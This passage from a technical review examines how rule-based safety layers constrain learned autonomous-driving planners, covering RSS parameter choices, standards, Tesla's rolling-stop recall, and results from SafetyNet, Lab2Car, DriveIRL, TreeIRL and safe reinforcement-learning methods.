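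Choosing the wrong region can also cause a crash. Suppose the car ahead can brake at 1 g, and the rule is set for an ego vehicle that brakes at 0.4 g when it can manage only 0.3 g. The ego vehicle will keep a gap of 70 metres when it needs 100, and in the worst case it will hit the car ahead at about 13 m/s. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, paid for this work and employed one of its three authors, so the objections come from people who wanted RSS to succeed.

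### What standards and regulators have fixed

The engineering association IEEE has a standard for these assumptions, IEEE 2846. In its slides on the draft, IEEE (2022) explains that it covers behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", defined as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The standard describes common situations, such as following another vehicle or approaching a junction with a blocked view, and lists the quantities that a safety model must put a limit on in each.

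When the ego vehicle follows another road user, the standard requires the developer to assume that the other will not brake harder than some maximum. The slides give this maximum as a symbol, with no value. A developer who assumed 6 m/s² and one who assumed 10 m/s² would both meet this requirement.

A companion review of 30 technical documents shows how hard it would be to agree on values. The pedestrian speeds in it range from an average of 1.5 m/s at a crosswalk to a maximum of 12.4 m/s for a runner. At 1.5 m/s, someone standing 3 metres from a car's path would reach it in two seconds, which is long enough for the car to slow down a great deal. At 12.4 m/s, they would reach it in a quarter of a second, and the car could hardly slow down at all. A rule based on the higher speed would therefore make the car drive very slowly past everyone on the pavement.

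IEEE (2022) lists the standard as active, with an amendment that adds lane changes and more types of road user. According to a status report from IEEE (2026), the approved draft of the amendment was on sale by May 2026, with formal publication due that summer. The eight companies that vote in the working group include Waymo, Nvidia, Zoox and Aurora, so the firms that write the assumptions must also work under them. Regulators sometimes attend as observers.

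IEEE (2024) describes a further document, IEEE 3321, as guidance on identifying reasonable values for a given situation and checking them against the safety model's output. The developer still chooses the values. IEEE's working group also warns that the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and that compliance does not guarantee a safe system.

The 2022 slides list only two numerical assumptions of this kind in existing rules. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping treats any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. A German rule let developers assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². If the ego vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² and the car ahead at 10 m/s², with the other values from the motorway example, the minimum gap is 66 metres.

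For following distance, Germany's regulation on autonomous vehicles, which Verkehrslexikon reproduces as amended in May 2026, refers to section 4 of the road traffic code. That section requires drivers to leave enough room to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, but it gives no braking rate. The regulator has therefore left the most important numbers in RSS to the developer, whereas Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted the regulator to set them.

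The regulation is more exact about cars that cut in. It assumes that the ego vehicle starts to react within 0.1 seconds and reaches 6 m/s² of braking 0.3 seconds later. If a car cuts in while travelling 60 km/h slower, the ego vehicle must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is at least 1.64 seconds. For vehicles that carry standing or unbelted passengers, the braking figure drops to 2.4 m/s² and the time-to-collision threshold rises to 3.63 seconds. When the ego vehicle crosses the path of a road user with priority, the time to collision must stay above 3 seconds. A manufacturer may depart from these values if it can justify and document the change.

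Numbers from a government regulation can be dangerous when used for a purpose they weren't written for. The regulation's cut-in figures for the ego vehicle describe the best response to another driver's mistake. If an engineer used them for ordinary following, behind a car that brakes at 8 m/s², the minimum gap at 30 m/s would be about 27 metres, barely more than the tailgater's 24.

### Calibrating the rule to human driving

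When neither physics nor regulation determines a value, engineers often base it on recordings of traffic. Lin and colleagues mention studies that chose RSS parameters using highD, a dataset of drone recordings of German motorways, and others that calibrated RSS for cut-ins. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) followed the method in IEEE 2846 and took numerical limits on other road users' movements from recorded behaviour.

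*SafeCast* (2025), a system for forecasting the movements of other road users, infers the maximum acceleration and braking in its RSS rules from the past trajectories of surrounding traffic. One stated aim is to make the rules less over-conservative.

It makes sense to use such data because the limit on other cars' braking is a claim about what other people do, which only observation can test. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* points out that human drivers don't expect the car ahead to brake like a racing car, and that a vehicle that expected this would hold up traffic and annoy people. The problem with ordinary recordings is that they contain very few emergencies.

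Suppose an engineer records a day of motorway traffic in which nobody brakes harder than 5 m/s². If the rule uses that figure as the hardest the car ahead can brake, the minimum gap in the motorway example falls from 79 to 45 metres. When a car ahead later brakes at 8 m/s², an ego vehicle following at that gap and braking at the planned 4 m/s² will hit it at about 16 m/s. The day of recordings was too small a sample to include the hard braking that the rule is meant to handle.

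Human driving habits re-enter the rule more directly when engineers adjust it until it accepts the gaps that people leave. This is a reasonable aim, since an ego vehicle that follows a rule most drivers break will obstruct traffic. But raising only the ego vehicle's braking in the rule, from 4 to 7.4 m/s², reduces the minimum gap to 24 metres, so the rule now allows the tailgater's gap. A good car can brake that hard on a dry road, and the conditions of the proof still hold.

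If the style cost came from the same recordings, the planner would choose 24 metres, the rule layer would allow it, and the log would contain no interventions. An engineer who judged the system by how rarely the rule layer intervened would count this as a success. Containment requires the rule to come from a different source than the style cost, or at least from one that doesn't have the same faults.

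Calibrating to the advice drivers receive is safer than calibrating to how they drive. German drivers learn to keep a distance in metres equal to half their speed in km/h. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* sets the ego vehicle's braking at 6 m/s² so that the RSS distance roughly matches this rule of thumb. The two are close at motorway speeds, where the rule of thumb gives 54 metres at 108 km/h and 65 at 130 km/h, while RSS gives 53 and about 69. In town RSS is more lenient, requiring 21 metres at 50 km/h instead of 25.

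Drivers often leave smaller gaps than such advice recommends. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) compared gaps in US traffic recordings with a three-second rule and found that drivers fell short of it by around 10% on average. In one example, a car left 8.5 metres when the rule required 9.

Very different kinds of traffic can produce that average. If everyone leaves 2.7 seconds instead of 3, the average shortfall is 10%, and at 30 m/s they would all still satisfy the 79-metre RSS rule. The average is also about 10% if one driver in seven follows at 0.8 seconds and the rest comply, but then that driver is in serious danger. A developer who wants to know which habits the rule must restrict needs the whole distribution of gaps.

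How often people are found to break the RSS distance also depends on the parameters chosen. A driver who keeps a 50-metre gap at 30 m/s violates the rule if the ego vehicle's braking is set at 4 m/s², but complies if it is set at 6 m/s². The same recordings could therefore show widespread violation or near-perfect compliance. If the parameters were derived from human driving, high human compliance is only weak evidence for the rule.

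Human driving data can shape the test of a planner as well as its safety rule. Phan-Minh and colleagues took the thresholds for judging DriveIRL from expert driving, then adjusted them according to what worked on the Las Vegas Strip. One threshold requires the time to collision to stay above 0.95 seconds. If the experts had habitually driven with shorter times to collision, this threshold would probably have been lower, and a planner that copied them would have passed.

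### A rolling stop written as a rule

In these examples, driving habits enter a rule through its numbers. Tesla wrote one habit, the rolling stop, into its software as an explicit permission. In October 2020, it released the function to a small group of drivers testing Full Self-Driving (Beta), its most advanced driver-assistance software.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the US road safety regulator, sets out how it worked. The car could pass through an all-way stop, a junction where every approach has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph (2.5 m/s) without first stopping. Seven conditions had to hold:

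1. The function was switched on in the driver's settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. Visibility was sufficient.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

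The conditions show that the designers had thought about risk. At 2.5 m/s, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² stops in about two metres. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries connected with the function, and Insurance Journal (2022) reported Elon Musk's comment that "there were no safety issues". But two of the conditions depend on the car detecting anyone nearby. A full stop gives the sensors and the driver more time to notice someone they first missed, and the function removed that time in cases where the car had detected no one.

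Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 and decided on 20 January to disable the function. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles. Tesla planned to make the change through an over-the-air update starting in early February.

This case is a problem for the containment claim. A rule layer with these seven conditions would have allowed a learned rolling stop without intervening, although the stop-sign shield described earlier would have blocked it. The habit was in the fixed rules, as the relocation claim predicts.

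The case also shows an advantage of written rules. The regulator could discuss the permission's speed threshold and list of conditions with Tesla, which decided to withdraw the permission ten days after the first January meeting. A preference for rolling stops spread across a neural network's weights would have been harder to find and to remove with confidence. Even so, the written permission had been in use on public roads for 15 months.

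Disabling the rolling stop did not end the problem. In February 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with the Beta software, and Fortune (2023) reported that the examples of unsafe behaviour at junctions again included failing to stop completely. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085*, the regulator had raised concerns that January about how the software drove in four kinds of road environment, and had asked Tesla to file a recall. Withdrawing permission for a rolling stop is not enough if the rest of the planner can still produce one, so the rule layer also has to require a complete stop.

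## Joining the two layers in a moving car

A rule that requires a complete stop has no effect until software applies it to the learned planner's proposals, many times a second. Engineers have four main ways of doing this:

1. Remove the unsafe candidates first, and let the style cost choose among the rest.
2. Let the learned planner choose first, and replace an unsafe choice with the nearest safe trajectory.
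3. Correct the learned trajectory with an optimiser, which changes it until it satisfies the rule.
4. Let a search program propose safe candidates for the current scene, and let the style cost rank them.

The same rule can lead to different driving depending on how the planner joins the two layers. In the three-candidate example, the ego vehicle can follow at 0.8, 1.6 or 2.4 seconds, with rewards of −1, −2 and −3. If the rule requires at least 1.3 seconds, removing the 0.8-second candidate raises the probability of the 1.6-second candidate from 0.24 to 0.73 and that of the 2.4-second candidate from 0.09 to 0.27, and the planner takes the 1.6-second gap.

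Replacement gives the same gap if the rule layer has the same two safe candidates to choose from. The result can differ when there are several ways to reach that gap. For example, the ego vehicle could ease off now (reward −2), or hold its speed for another second and then brake firmly (reward −4). The late-braking plan stays close to the rejected one for longer, so a rule layer that picks the nearest safe trajectory may choose it, even though its style reward is lower.

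An optimiser that changes the learned plan as little as possible will choose a gap of 1.3 seconds, the shortest allowed. A search over gaps spaced a tenth of a second apart will choose the same one, because this style cost is lowest at the shortest allowed gap. With only three candidates, the ego vehicle had 0.3 seconds to spare, or 9 metres at 30 m/s, because no candidate lay closer to the limit. Finer methods remove that accidental margin, so safety depends more on whether 1.3 seconds was the right limit.

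### Replacing an unsafe choice

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, put the replacement method on a car in downtown San Francisco. They worked at Level 5, a self-driving division of Toyota's Woven Planet. Their learned planner copied 300 hours of expert driving and produced one trajectory at a time, with no style cost to rank alternatives. A rule layer, which they called the fallback layer, checked three things:

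- whether the car could physically follow the trajectory, with limits on acceleration, jerk and steering
- whether the trajectory ran a red light or a stop sign, violated right of way or left the drivable surface
- whether it overlapped another road user's predicted position, or broke limits on distance, headway or time to collision

If any check failed, the fallback layer generated a set of lane-aligned trajectories that kept a speed, kept a distance or made an emergency stop. It ran the same checks on each one, and the car followed whichever of the trajectories that passed was closest to the learned trajectory.

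The team simulated 80 hours of recorded scenes with and without this layer. Other road users kept to their recorded paths but could slow down to avoid a collision. The table gives events per 1,000 simulated miles:

| Event | Definition | Learned planner alone | With fallback layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Within 5 cm of a road user, obstacle or road boundary | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close call | No collision, but within 25 cm of a road user, under 1.5 s to collision or under 1 s of headway | 74.5 | 45.0 |
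| Discomfort braking | Jerk below −5 m/s³ | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passiveness | Over 5 m/s slower than the recorded driver, and behind that driver's position | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The learned planner was poor on its own, with a collision every 11 miles. The fallback layer prevented 95% of these collisions, which still left one every 217 miles. Close calls fell by only 40%. That figure probably understates the improvement, because a scene counts as a close call only if there is no collision, and some prevented collisions will have become close calls.

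The 92% fall in discomfort braking is surprising for a safety layer. Vitelli and colleagues explain that they usually set the jerk and acceleration limits tighter than the car's physical limits to keep the ride comfortable. The rule layer was therefore also enforcing a hand-written driving style.

With the layer, the car had 63 more passive events per 1,000 miles, an increase of 29.5%. Vitelli and colleagues considered this increase necessary to reduce collisions and close calls, though they hoped to make the layer less conservative.

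They also trained planners on 5, 50 and 150 hours of driving. Those with less than 50 hours drove erratically on their own, and some didn't move at all. With the fallback layer on, safety and comfort events other than passiveness stayed close to zero for every planner. This is good evidence for containment, since the learned part changed a lot while the rules stayed fixed. But the planners differed in skill and all copied the same pool of expert driving, and none was a competent planner that had learned to tailgate.

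The most common reasons for an intervention were leaving the drivable surface, touching another road user's predicted position and keeping too small a gap. The team reviewed the failures by hand and found that the planner cut corners too closely and treated large vehicles as car-sized. Near traffic lights, it sometimes failed to give way to oncoming vehicles. They traced that fault to the random shifts in the car's starting position during training, not to the human drivers.

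The rule layer checked whether a trajectory left the drivable surface, but set no limit on how close the car could come to a lane boundary. In one simulated scene, the learned planner drove close to the dividing line, which the rules allowed. An oncoming vehicle then changed speed suddenly, contrary to the forecast, and no fallback trajectory could restore a comfortable distance between the two. Driving near the line looks like a matter of style, but it can leave the car too little room when the forecast is wrong. A planner could learn this habit from human drivers who stay close to the line, and these rules would not correct it until another vehicle was already too close.

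The car covered more than 150 miles on the road with safety drivers on board. The fallback layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. During that time, the car's style came from the lane-aligned trajectories, and the learned planner influenced only which of them the car followed.

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that checks the final throttle, brake and steering command against five rules. The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and fast turns. The obstacle rule uses an RSS-style stopping distance. Each rule limits one control, and the guard replaces an unsafe command with the nearest one that satisfies all five rules.

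In tests on 100 simulated routes with unfamiliar objects and layouts, adding the guard to an existing end-to-end driving network reduced the share of routes with a pedestrian collision from 6.3% to 3.0%, and the share with a vehicle collision from 4.7% to 3.3%. But the share with a penalty for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and more runs timed out. On matching routes with familiar objects, the guard reduced the success rate from 93.3% to 92.3%.

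The obstacle rule has an exception that weakens containment. The rule applies to obstacles inside a corridor around the learned planner's path, but the corridor narrows when that path bends around something. This exception keeps the guard from blocking a sensible evasive manoeuvre. However, it also makes the strictness of the rule depend on the learned plan, whereas the minimum gap in RSS does not. A planner that had learned to squeeze past cyclists would produce paths that narrow the corridor.

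### Correcting the whole trajectory

Barrier functions correct one command at a time. Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues (2024), in *Lab2Car*, described a way to correct a plan several seconds long, which Motional used to try out experimental planners on real cars. It treats the learned trajectory as a rough sketch and works in four steps:

1. Fit a smooth curve to the sketch.
2. Project the road edges and the predicted positions of other road users onto that curve.
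3. Convert them into limits on how far the car may move left, right and forward at each moment.
4. Find the jerk and steering changes that keep the car within those limits, while balancing comfort against closeness to the sketch.

The last step uses model-predictive control, which relies on a model of the vehicle to optimise a sequence of controls and repeats the calculation as the car moves.

Heim and colleagues tested this on Urban Driver, a planner that imitates human trajectories, in 1,602 simulated scenes of 30 seconds each. The results below are averages per scene:

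| Version of Lab2Car | Front collisions | Acceleration violations | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids fixed obstacles only | 0.063 | 0.216 | 214 m |
| Also avoids moving road users | 0.008 | 0.718 | 136 m |
| The same, but without following the sketch's timing and speed | 0.019 | 1.021 | 183 m |

Avoiding moving road users cut collisions by 87%, but the car covered 36% less distance and broke the acceleration limit more than three times as often. Heim and colleagues suspected that the optimiser had conflicting objectives, such as braking for an obstacle while following a plan to accelerate. When they no longer required it to match the plan's timing and speed, the car travelled further. Collisions rose from about 13 to about 30 across the scenes, which they describe as a small loss of safety, and comfort got worse.

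A bad habit in the learned layer can still affect the driving after the rule layer has blocked its most dangerous result. If the learned layer's sketched trajectory repeatedly leaves too short a gap, the optimiser keeps balancing that trajectory against the minimum gap, and the passengers feel uneven braking.

On a private track, the safety driver had to take over twice to prevent a collision when Lab2Car ignored moving vehicles, and not at all when it accounted for them. But Urban Driver repeatedly stopped and failed to set off again, so the team kept that planner off public roads. Heim and colleagues suggest using Lab2Car as "training wheels" while a planner improves. They note that its corrections can mask unsafe behaviour, and recommend comparing each sketch with the trajectory the car drove. Counting collisions alone would not show how often Lab2Car had corrected the planner.

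### Filtering DriveIRL's candidates

DriveIRL's safety filter limits the set of trajectories before the learned scorer chooses one. Phan-Minh and colleagues contrasted this with SafetyNet, which maps an already chosen trajectory onto a separate set. Because DriveIRL's scorer makes the final choice, the learned style still determines how the car drives within the permitted set.

They ran the trained planner on 3,000 ten-second test scenes, with and without the filter:

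| Measure | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Tailgating rate | 0.017 | 0.006 |
| Comfort score (higher is better) | 0.830 | 0.815 |
| Progress score (higher is better) | 0.986 | 0.971 |
| Difference from the human's driving | 2.351 | 2.204 |

The collision rates correspond to about nine and three scenes, so that difference is weak evidence. The fall in tailgating, from about 51 scenes to 18, is much clearer. But the filter rejects candidates using the same 1.5-metre threshold that the test uses to define tailgating, so some improvement was almost certain.

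The filter also brought the car's driving slightly closer to the human's. The human drivers in these scenes never came within 1.5 metres, so the filter eliminated some of the scorer's errors when it removed candidates that came that close.

On the Las Vegas Strip, the car without the filter drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route. The safety driver took over twice because of undesired behaviour, and otherwise only where the test rules required it. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the safety driver took over only where required. Two takeovers for undesired behaviour are too few to establish a rate. Even if the filter had made no difference, there would have been about a one-in-five chance of no such takeovers in 6.9 miles.

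Tomov and colleagues at Motional later tested the filter on a harder set of scenes, 134 simulated cut-ins in which another vehicle appeared abruptly at close range. The filter reduced DriveIRL's collision rate from 0.34 to 0.16, or from about 46 scenes to 21. It also lowered the comfort score from 0.86 to 0.75, a much bigger loss than in ordinary traffic. In the examples the team examined, DriveIRL braked too little or too late without the filter, and too early and too hard with it.

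### Letting a search propose the candidates

Tomov and colleagues attributed this to the candidates. DriveIRL's generator uses the same list of targets in every scene. (In this comparison, the targets were preset distances ahead, not the constant accelerations used in 2022.) In most scenes, most of the candidates speed up or slow down too much. After the filter removes the dangerous ones, the rest may all be uncomfortable or slow, so the scorer can only choose the least bad. Sometimes there is no suitable candidate even before filtering.

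In the three-candidate example, a rule that required 1.7 seconds would leave only the candidate with a 2.4-second gap. The ego vehicle would drop back much further than necessary, and an observer might blame the rule for timid driving when the fault was the lack of a candidate at 1.8 seconds.

Their answer was TreeIRL, which keeps DriveIRL's kind of scorer but replaces the generator with Monte Carlo tree search, the method that the Go program AlphaGo used to explore possible moves. At each half-second step, the simulated car can change its acceleration in one of five ways, with a jerk of −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 m/s³. Over eight seconds that gives 5¹⁶, or about 150 billion, possible sequences. The search tries 400 of them, in four repeated stages:

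1. Follow the branches that have scored well so far, with some preference for branches it has rarely tried.
2. Add a new step at the end of the chosen branch.
3. Estimate how the rest of the drive would go, using the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for car-following.
4. Use the result to update the scores of all the steps that led there.

TreeIRL then takes 100 of the most visited branches, extends each into a full trajectory and passes them to the learned scorer, instead of carrying out the best first step as a search program normally would. These trajectories cluster around a sensible response to the scene, such as slowing for a car that is about to cut in, so the scorer can choose between gentle and abrupt versions of it. The search takes about 10 milliseconds on one processor thread.

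In the 134 cut-ins, TreeIRL had a collision rate of 0.19 and a comfort score of 0.87. That is about four more collisions than filtered DriveIRL, which could be chance, with none of the loss of comfort. The team then drove four planners on public roads in Las Vegas:

| | DriveIRL | DriveIRL with filter | Search without learned scorer | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 64.3 | 87.9 | 115.8 | 268.4 |
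| Miles per safety takeover | 1.43 | 6.76 | 7.68 | 17.89 |
| Miles per takeover to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead | 2.57 | 87.9 | 57.9 | No events |
| Miles per traffic-light takeover | 8.04 | 12.56 | 19.3 | 67.1 |
| Miles per slow-driving event | 5.85 | 2.84 | No events | 134.2 |
| Miles per discomfort event | 1.74 | 1.05 | 1.40 | 2.42 |

Road tests of DriveIRL support containment for the one hazard its filter's rule covers. Safety drivers took over from the unfiltered version 25 times in 64 miles to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, and from the filtered version once in 88 miles. The filter helped much less at traffic lights, where takeovers fell from eight to seven, because it checks only the distance to the road user ahead. It also slowed the car's progress considerably, with slow-driving events rising from 11 to 31.

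The filter's thresholds may cause some of that slowness, since they require longer gaps than the skilled drivers sometimes left. Tomov and colleagues attribute the problem to missing candidates, but an overly strict rule would have a similar effect. Running TreeIRL's candidates through the same filter would help separate the two causes.

TreeIRL has no such filter. Its search penalises collisions, using weights the engineers set by hand, and adds these penalties to those for discomfort and lost speed. Braking at 7 m/s², the hardest the search allows, adds a penalty of 0.2 × 7², or 9.8, for each half-second step. Overlapping with the car ahead at a relative speed of 1 m/s adds 10 × 1², or 10, so a step of very hard braking and a step of slow collision receive about the same penalty. Stopping half a metre short of the other car adds 22.5, more than overlapping with it at 1 m/s, because a separate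 penalty applies to gaps under 2 metres but not to an overlap.

A collision at 10 m/s adds a penalty of 1,000 per step, so the search will strongly avoid serious crashes whenever it finds an alternative. But the penalty doesn't rule them out, and the learned scorer can choose any of the 100 candidates. The planner with the best road results in this comparison therefore has no permitted set. It makes the kind of trade-off that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues in 2016 wanted to keep out of safety decisions, and any misspecification is in the weights.

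The road results are too limited to show whether this matters. TreeIRL had 15 safety takeovers and filtered DriveIRL had 13. If takeovers are independent events, TreeIRL's 2.6-fold advantage could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 5.6-fold. TreeIRL also drove only 268 miles, far too few to show how often the penalties would permit a serious crash. Tomov and colleagues write that TreeIRL was about two orders of magnitude safer than DriveIRL on the road. That fits the takeovers for vehicles ahead, but the improvement across all safety takeovers was 12.5-fold.

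Takeovers are also subjective, because a safety driver intervenes when the car seems unsafe. When the team simulated what would have happened without them, many proved unnecessary. The team argues that a passenger's sense of safety is still worth measuring. For the containment claim, however, a planner that brakes late but adequately should not count as a failure.

The planners also used different software to turn their plans into motion. Both versions of DriveIRL used Lab2Car, set to ignore other road users, while TreeIRL and the plain search used a lighter smoother. The team had found that DriveIRL worked better with Lab2Car and the search worked better with the smoother. This gave each design a fair chance, but part of the difference in their results may come from the smoothing.

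Comparing TreeIRL with the plain search avoids that problem because both use the same search and smoother. The learned scorer raised the distance between safety takeovers from 7.68 to 17.89 miles and made jerky driving much rarer. Here, scoring for style seems to have made the car safer, or at least made it feel safer to the safety driver. The scorer learned from expert drivers, though, so the result doesn't show what a scorer trained on tailgaters would choose from the same 100 candidates.

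Motional still favours some kind of separate safety layer. Its chief executive, Major (2025), writes in *How Motional is Accelerating Scale, Affordability and Safety with Large Driving Models* that end-to-end networks alone may get 80 to 95% of the way, which is not enough to remove the driver. Motional now combines large learned models with what Major calls "safety backstops".

### When every candidate fails

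A rule layer can reject every candidate the planner proposes, so the car needs a fallback. The simplest is an emergency stop. A better set of candidates makes these stops rarer.

*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) gets more variety by running two planners together, one mostly learned and one hand-written. A shared check rejects any trajectory that leads to a predicted at-fault collision within two seconds. A hand-written score then picks the best of what remains, and if nothing remains, the car makes an emergency stop. In 1,118 simulated scenes, at least one planner failed the check in 0.70% of time steps, but both failed in only 0.12%, so when one proposal was unsafe, the other planner usually had a usable one.

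Adding the second planner did not reduce collisions. With the shared check, there were 15 at-fault collisions using the learned planner alone, 17 using the hand-written one and 16 using both. Without the check, the two planners together had 40. Le Large and colleagues examined the 16 and attributed 12 to faults in the benchmark. The other four came from noisy perception and from a forecast that assumes every road user will keep a constant speed and direction.

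Their experiment also shows how much the details of a rule can matter. Each planner originally had its own emergency check, which worked only below 5 m/s and braked at 4.05 m/s², the benchmark's limit for comfortable braking. Le Large and colleagues applied the check at all speeds and raised the braking rate to 8 m/s². At-fault collisions fell from 25 to 15 for one planner and from 25 to 17 for the other. Both planners generated trajectories as before, so the improvement came from correcting the rule layer, which had used a comfort limit for emergency braking. The relocation claim predicts errors of this kind, but this one was easy to find and could be fixed without retraining.

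*AutoAgent0* (2026) adds a search that starts only after the rules have rejected all the learned planner's proposals. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, picks a type of manoeuvre, such as braking, creeping forward, passing an obstacle or reversing. Ordinary code generates trajectories of that type, and the rule layer checks them against the same rules it applies to the learned planner's proposals. If they fail, the model receives the reasons and adjusts the manoeuvre or tries another.

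In simulation, this improved the success rates of three different driving systems and nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals. In some scenes the car avoided the collision but then stood still, because no available manoeuvre passed the check. Comfort also fell, because the recovery manoeuvres put safety and progress ahead of smoothness.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues found the same limit in their guard, which they write "cannot invent a safe trajectory the planner never proposed". In one scene, the learned planner headed into the oncoming lane. No permitted command would have continued the journey, so the car stopped and stayed there until the run timed out.

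Another solution is to send the planner the constraint early enough for it to change its plan. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), the safety layer sends its verified constraints to the planner before braking is necessary. In one set of simulations, the planner sometimes began a lane change in time to avoid an emergency stop, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs. In another simulator, where the planner responded late or not at all, every run ended early.

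## Training the learner with the rules switched on

SafetyNet and Lab2Car add the rule layer to planners that were trained without any rules. The alternative is to keep the rule layer active during training, so that the learner practises with the same constraints it will have on the road. This works for any method in which the learner practises driving in a simulator, including reinforcement learning and some kinds of imitation learning.

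### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts the methods by how they handle unsafe actions. Masking removes unsafe actions from the options before the learner chooses. Replacement swaps an unsafe choice for a safe one. Projection moves an unsafe choice to the nearest safe one.

In the earlier 32-metre example, the barrier rule allowed the ego vehicle an acceleration of at most −0.67 m/s², while the learned planner commanded +0.5 m/s². If the available accelerations are +0.5, 0, −1 and −2 m/s², masking leaves the learner a choice between −1 and −2. Replacement might apply a prepared emergency response of −4 m/s², or pick a permitted value at random. Projection applies −0.67 m/s².

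Masking is easy when the learner chooses from a short list. For continuous commands such as acceleration, Krasowski and colleagues shrink the full range of commands to fit the permitted range. Their version requires both ranges to have the same midpoint. This would rarely be true for a car too close to the one ahead, because the rule then permits only braking.

Projection has a different drawback, because it always puts the action on the edge of the permitted set. Krasowski and colleagues found that this often left few safe actions at the next step, and that several unsafe proposals in a row quickly made the set very small. They suggest moving the action some distance inside the edge.

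### What the learner is told

A reinforcement learner improves by using records of its experience. Each record contains the situation, an action, the reward and the next situation. When the rule layer changes an action, the developer has to decide which action and which reward go into the record. Suppose the learner proposes +0.5 m/s², the rule layer applies −0.67 m/s², and the resulting motion earns a reward of 2. The developer may also subtract 1 for the intervention. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four kinds of record:

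| Record | Action | Reward | What the learner can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | +0.5 | 2 | Proposing +0.5 works well |
| Penalty | +0.5 | 1 | Proposing +0.5 works less well than proposing −0.67 |
| Safe action | −0.67 | 2 | Proposing −0.67 works well |
| Both | +0.5 and −0.67, in separate records | 1 and 2 | The same as from the penalty and safe-action records together |

With projection and the naive record, every proposal above the limit produces the same motion and reward, so the reward does not discourage unsafe proposals. The safe-action record pairs the reward with the motion that earned it, but omits the proposal that caused the intervention. With masking from a list, the proposed and applied actions are always the same, so the two records are identical.

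Safe-action records also cause problems for algorithms that learn only from their own current choices, because the rule layer made the recorded choice. Krasowski and colleagues saw this when they trained proximal policy optimization, a common algorithm of this type, to stabilise a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. The drone chose from a list of actions, and the rule layer replaced unsafe choices with random safe ones. The rule layer still intervened in 82% of steps after training on safe-action records, compared with 2% after training on naive records.

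### Rules that arrive after training

Masking can lead to poor choices if developers add it only after training. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the learner first chooses between two branches. The upper branch leads to a total reward of 3 through an unsafe state, or 1 by a safe route. The lower branch is safe and leads to a total reward of 2.

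A learner trained without the rule values the upper branch at 3 and takes it. The mask then blocks the unsafe state, leaving only the route worth 1. If the mask is active during training, the learner values the upper branch at 1 and takes the lower branch instead. In driving, the upper branch could be a lane where the only quick way forward is through a gap that the rule forbids.

A scorer that ranks complete trajectories, such as DriveIRL's, partly avoids this problem, because removing one trajectory doesn't change the scores of the others. But its trajectories cover only a few seconds, so it can still choose one that ends where the rule leaves no good options.

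Kalweit and colleagues tested both approaches on simulated motorway lane changes. The learner could stay in its lane, move left or move right, and earned more reward the closer it came to its desired speed. The constraints required it to change lanes safely, keep right where there was room, and change lanes no more than twice in ten seconds. In all ten training runs, the learner with a mask added after training never changed lanes. Staying in lane was always safe, so it may have been the only action left whenever the mask blocked a lane change the learner preferred. The learner trained with the mask met every constraint at every step and drove close to its desired speed.

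The researchers also trained the masked version on about 5,000 human lane changes from the highD motorway recordings. It performed as well as the version trained in simulation with 20 to 40 vehicles on the road, but their performance differed more in heavier traffic. The experiment can't show whether masking prevents tailgating, because a separate controller handled acceleration and following distance.

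Interventions can also put a planner in situations it never encountered in training. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) describes a learner that copies a driver who always keeps a constant gap. The learner occasionally drifts too close to the car ahead. Without a rule layer, it recovers as it has learned to do. If a rule layer is added after training, the only action permitted is to move onto the hard shoulder, and the learner stays there because it has never been in that position before.

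Suppose the learner drifts once in 1,000 steps on average. If it recovers in two steps, it loses about 0.2 steps in a drive of 100 steps and 0.4 in a drive of 200. If it gets stuck for the rest of the drive, it loses about 5 steps out of 100 and 19 out of 200, so doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples the loss. Geiger and Straehle prove more generally that the imitation error grows at most in proportion to the length of the drive if the safety layer is active in training, but can grow with the square of the length if the layer is added only afterwards.

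Their proof assumes that the human drivers always act safely. They note that the advantage of training with the layer would be even larger if the drivers were sometimes unsafe. A planner that copies tailgaters triggers more interventions, so it would spend more time in situations it has not learned to handle.

Geiger and Straehle then trained imitators on about 1,500 vehicle paths from highD and ran them among recorded traffic that did not react:

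| Training method | Average distance from the human's position over 4 seconds | Runs with a crash or a departure from the road |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 0.44–0.47 | 11–13% |
| Penalty for collisions, no safety layer | 0.48–0.53 | 11–22% |
| Safety layer added after training | 0.59–0.60 | 0% |
| Safety layer active throughout | 0.57–0.60 | 0% |

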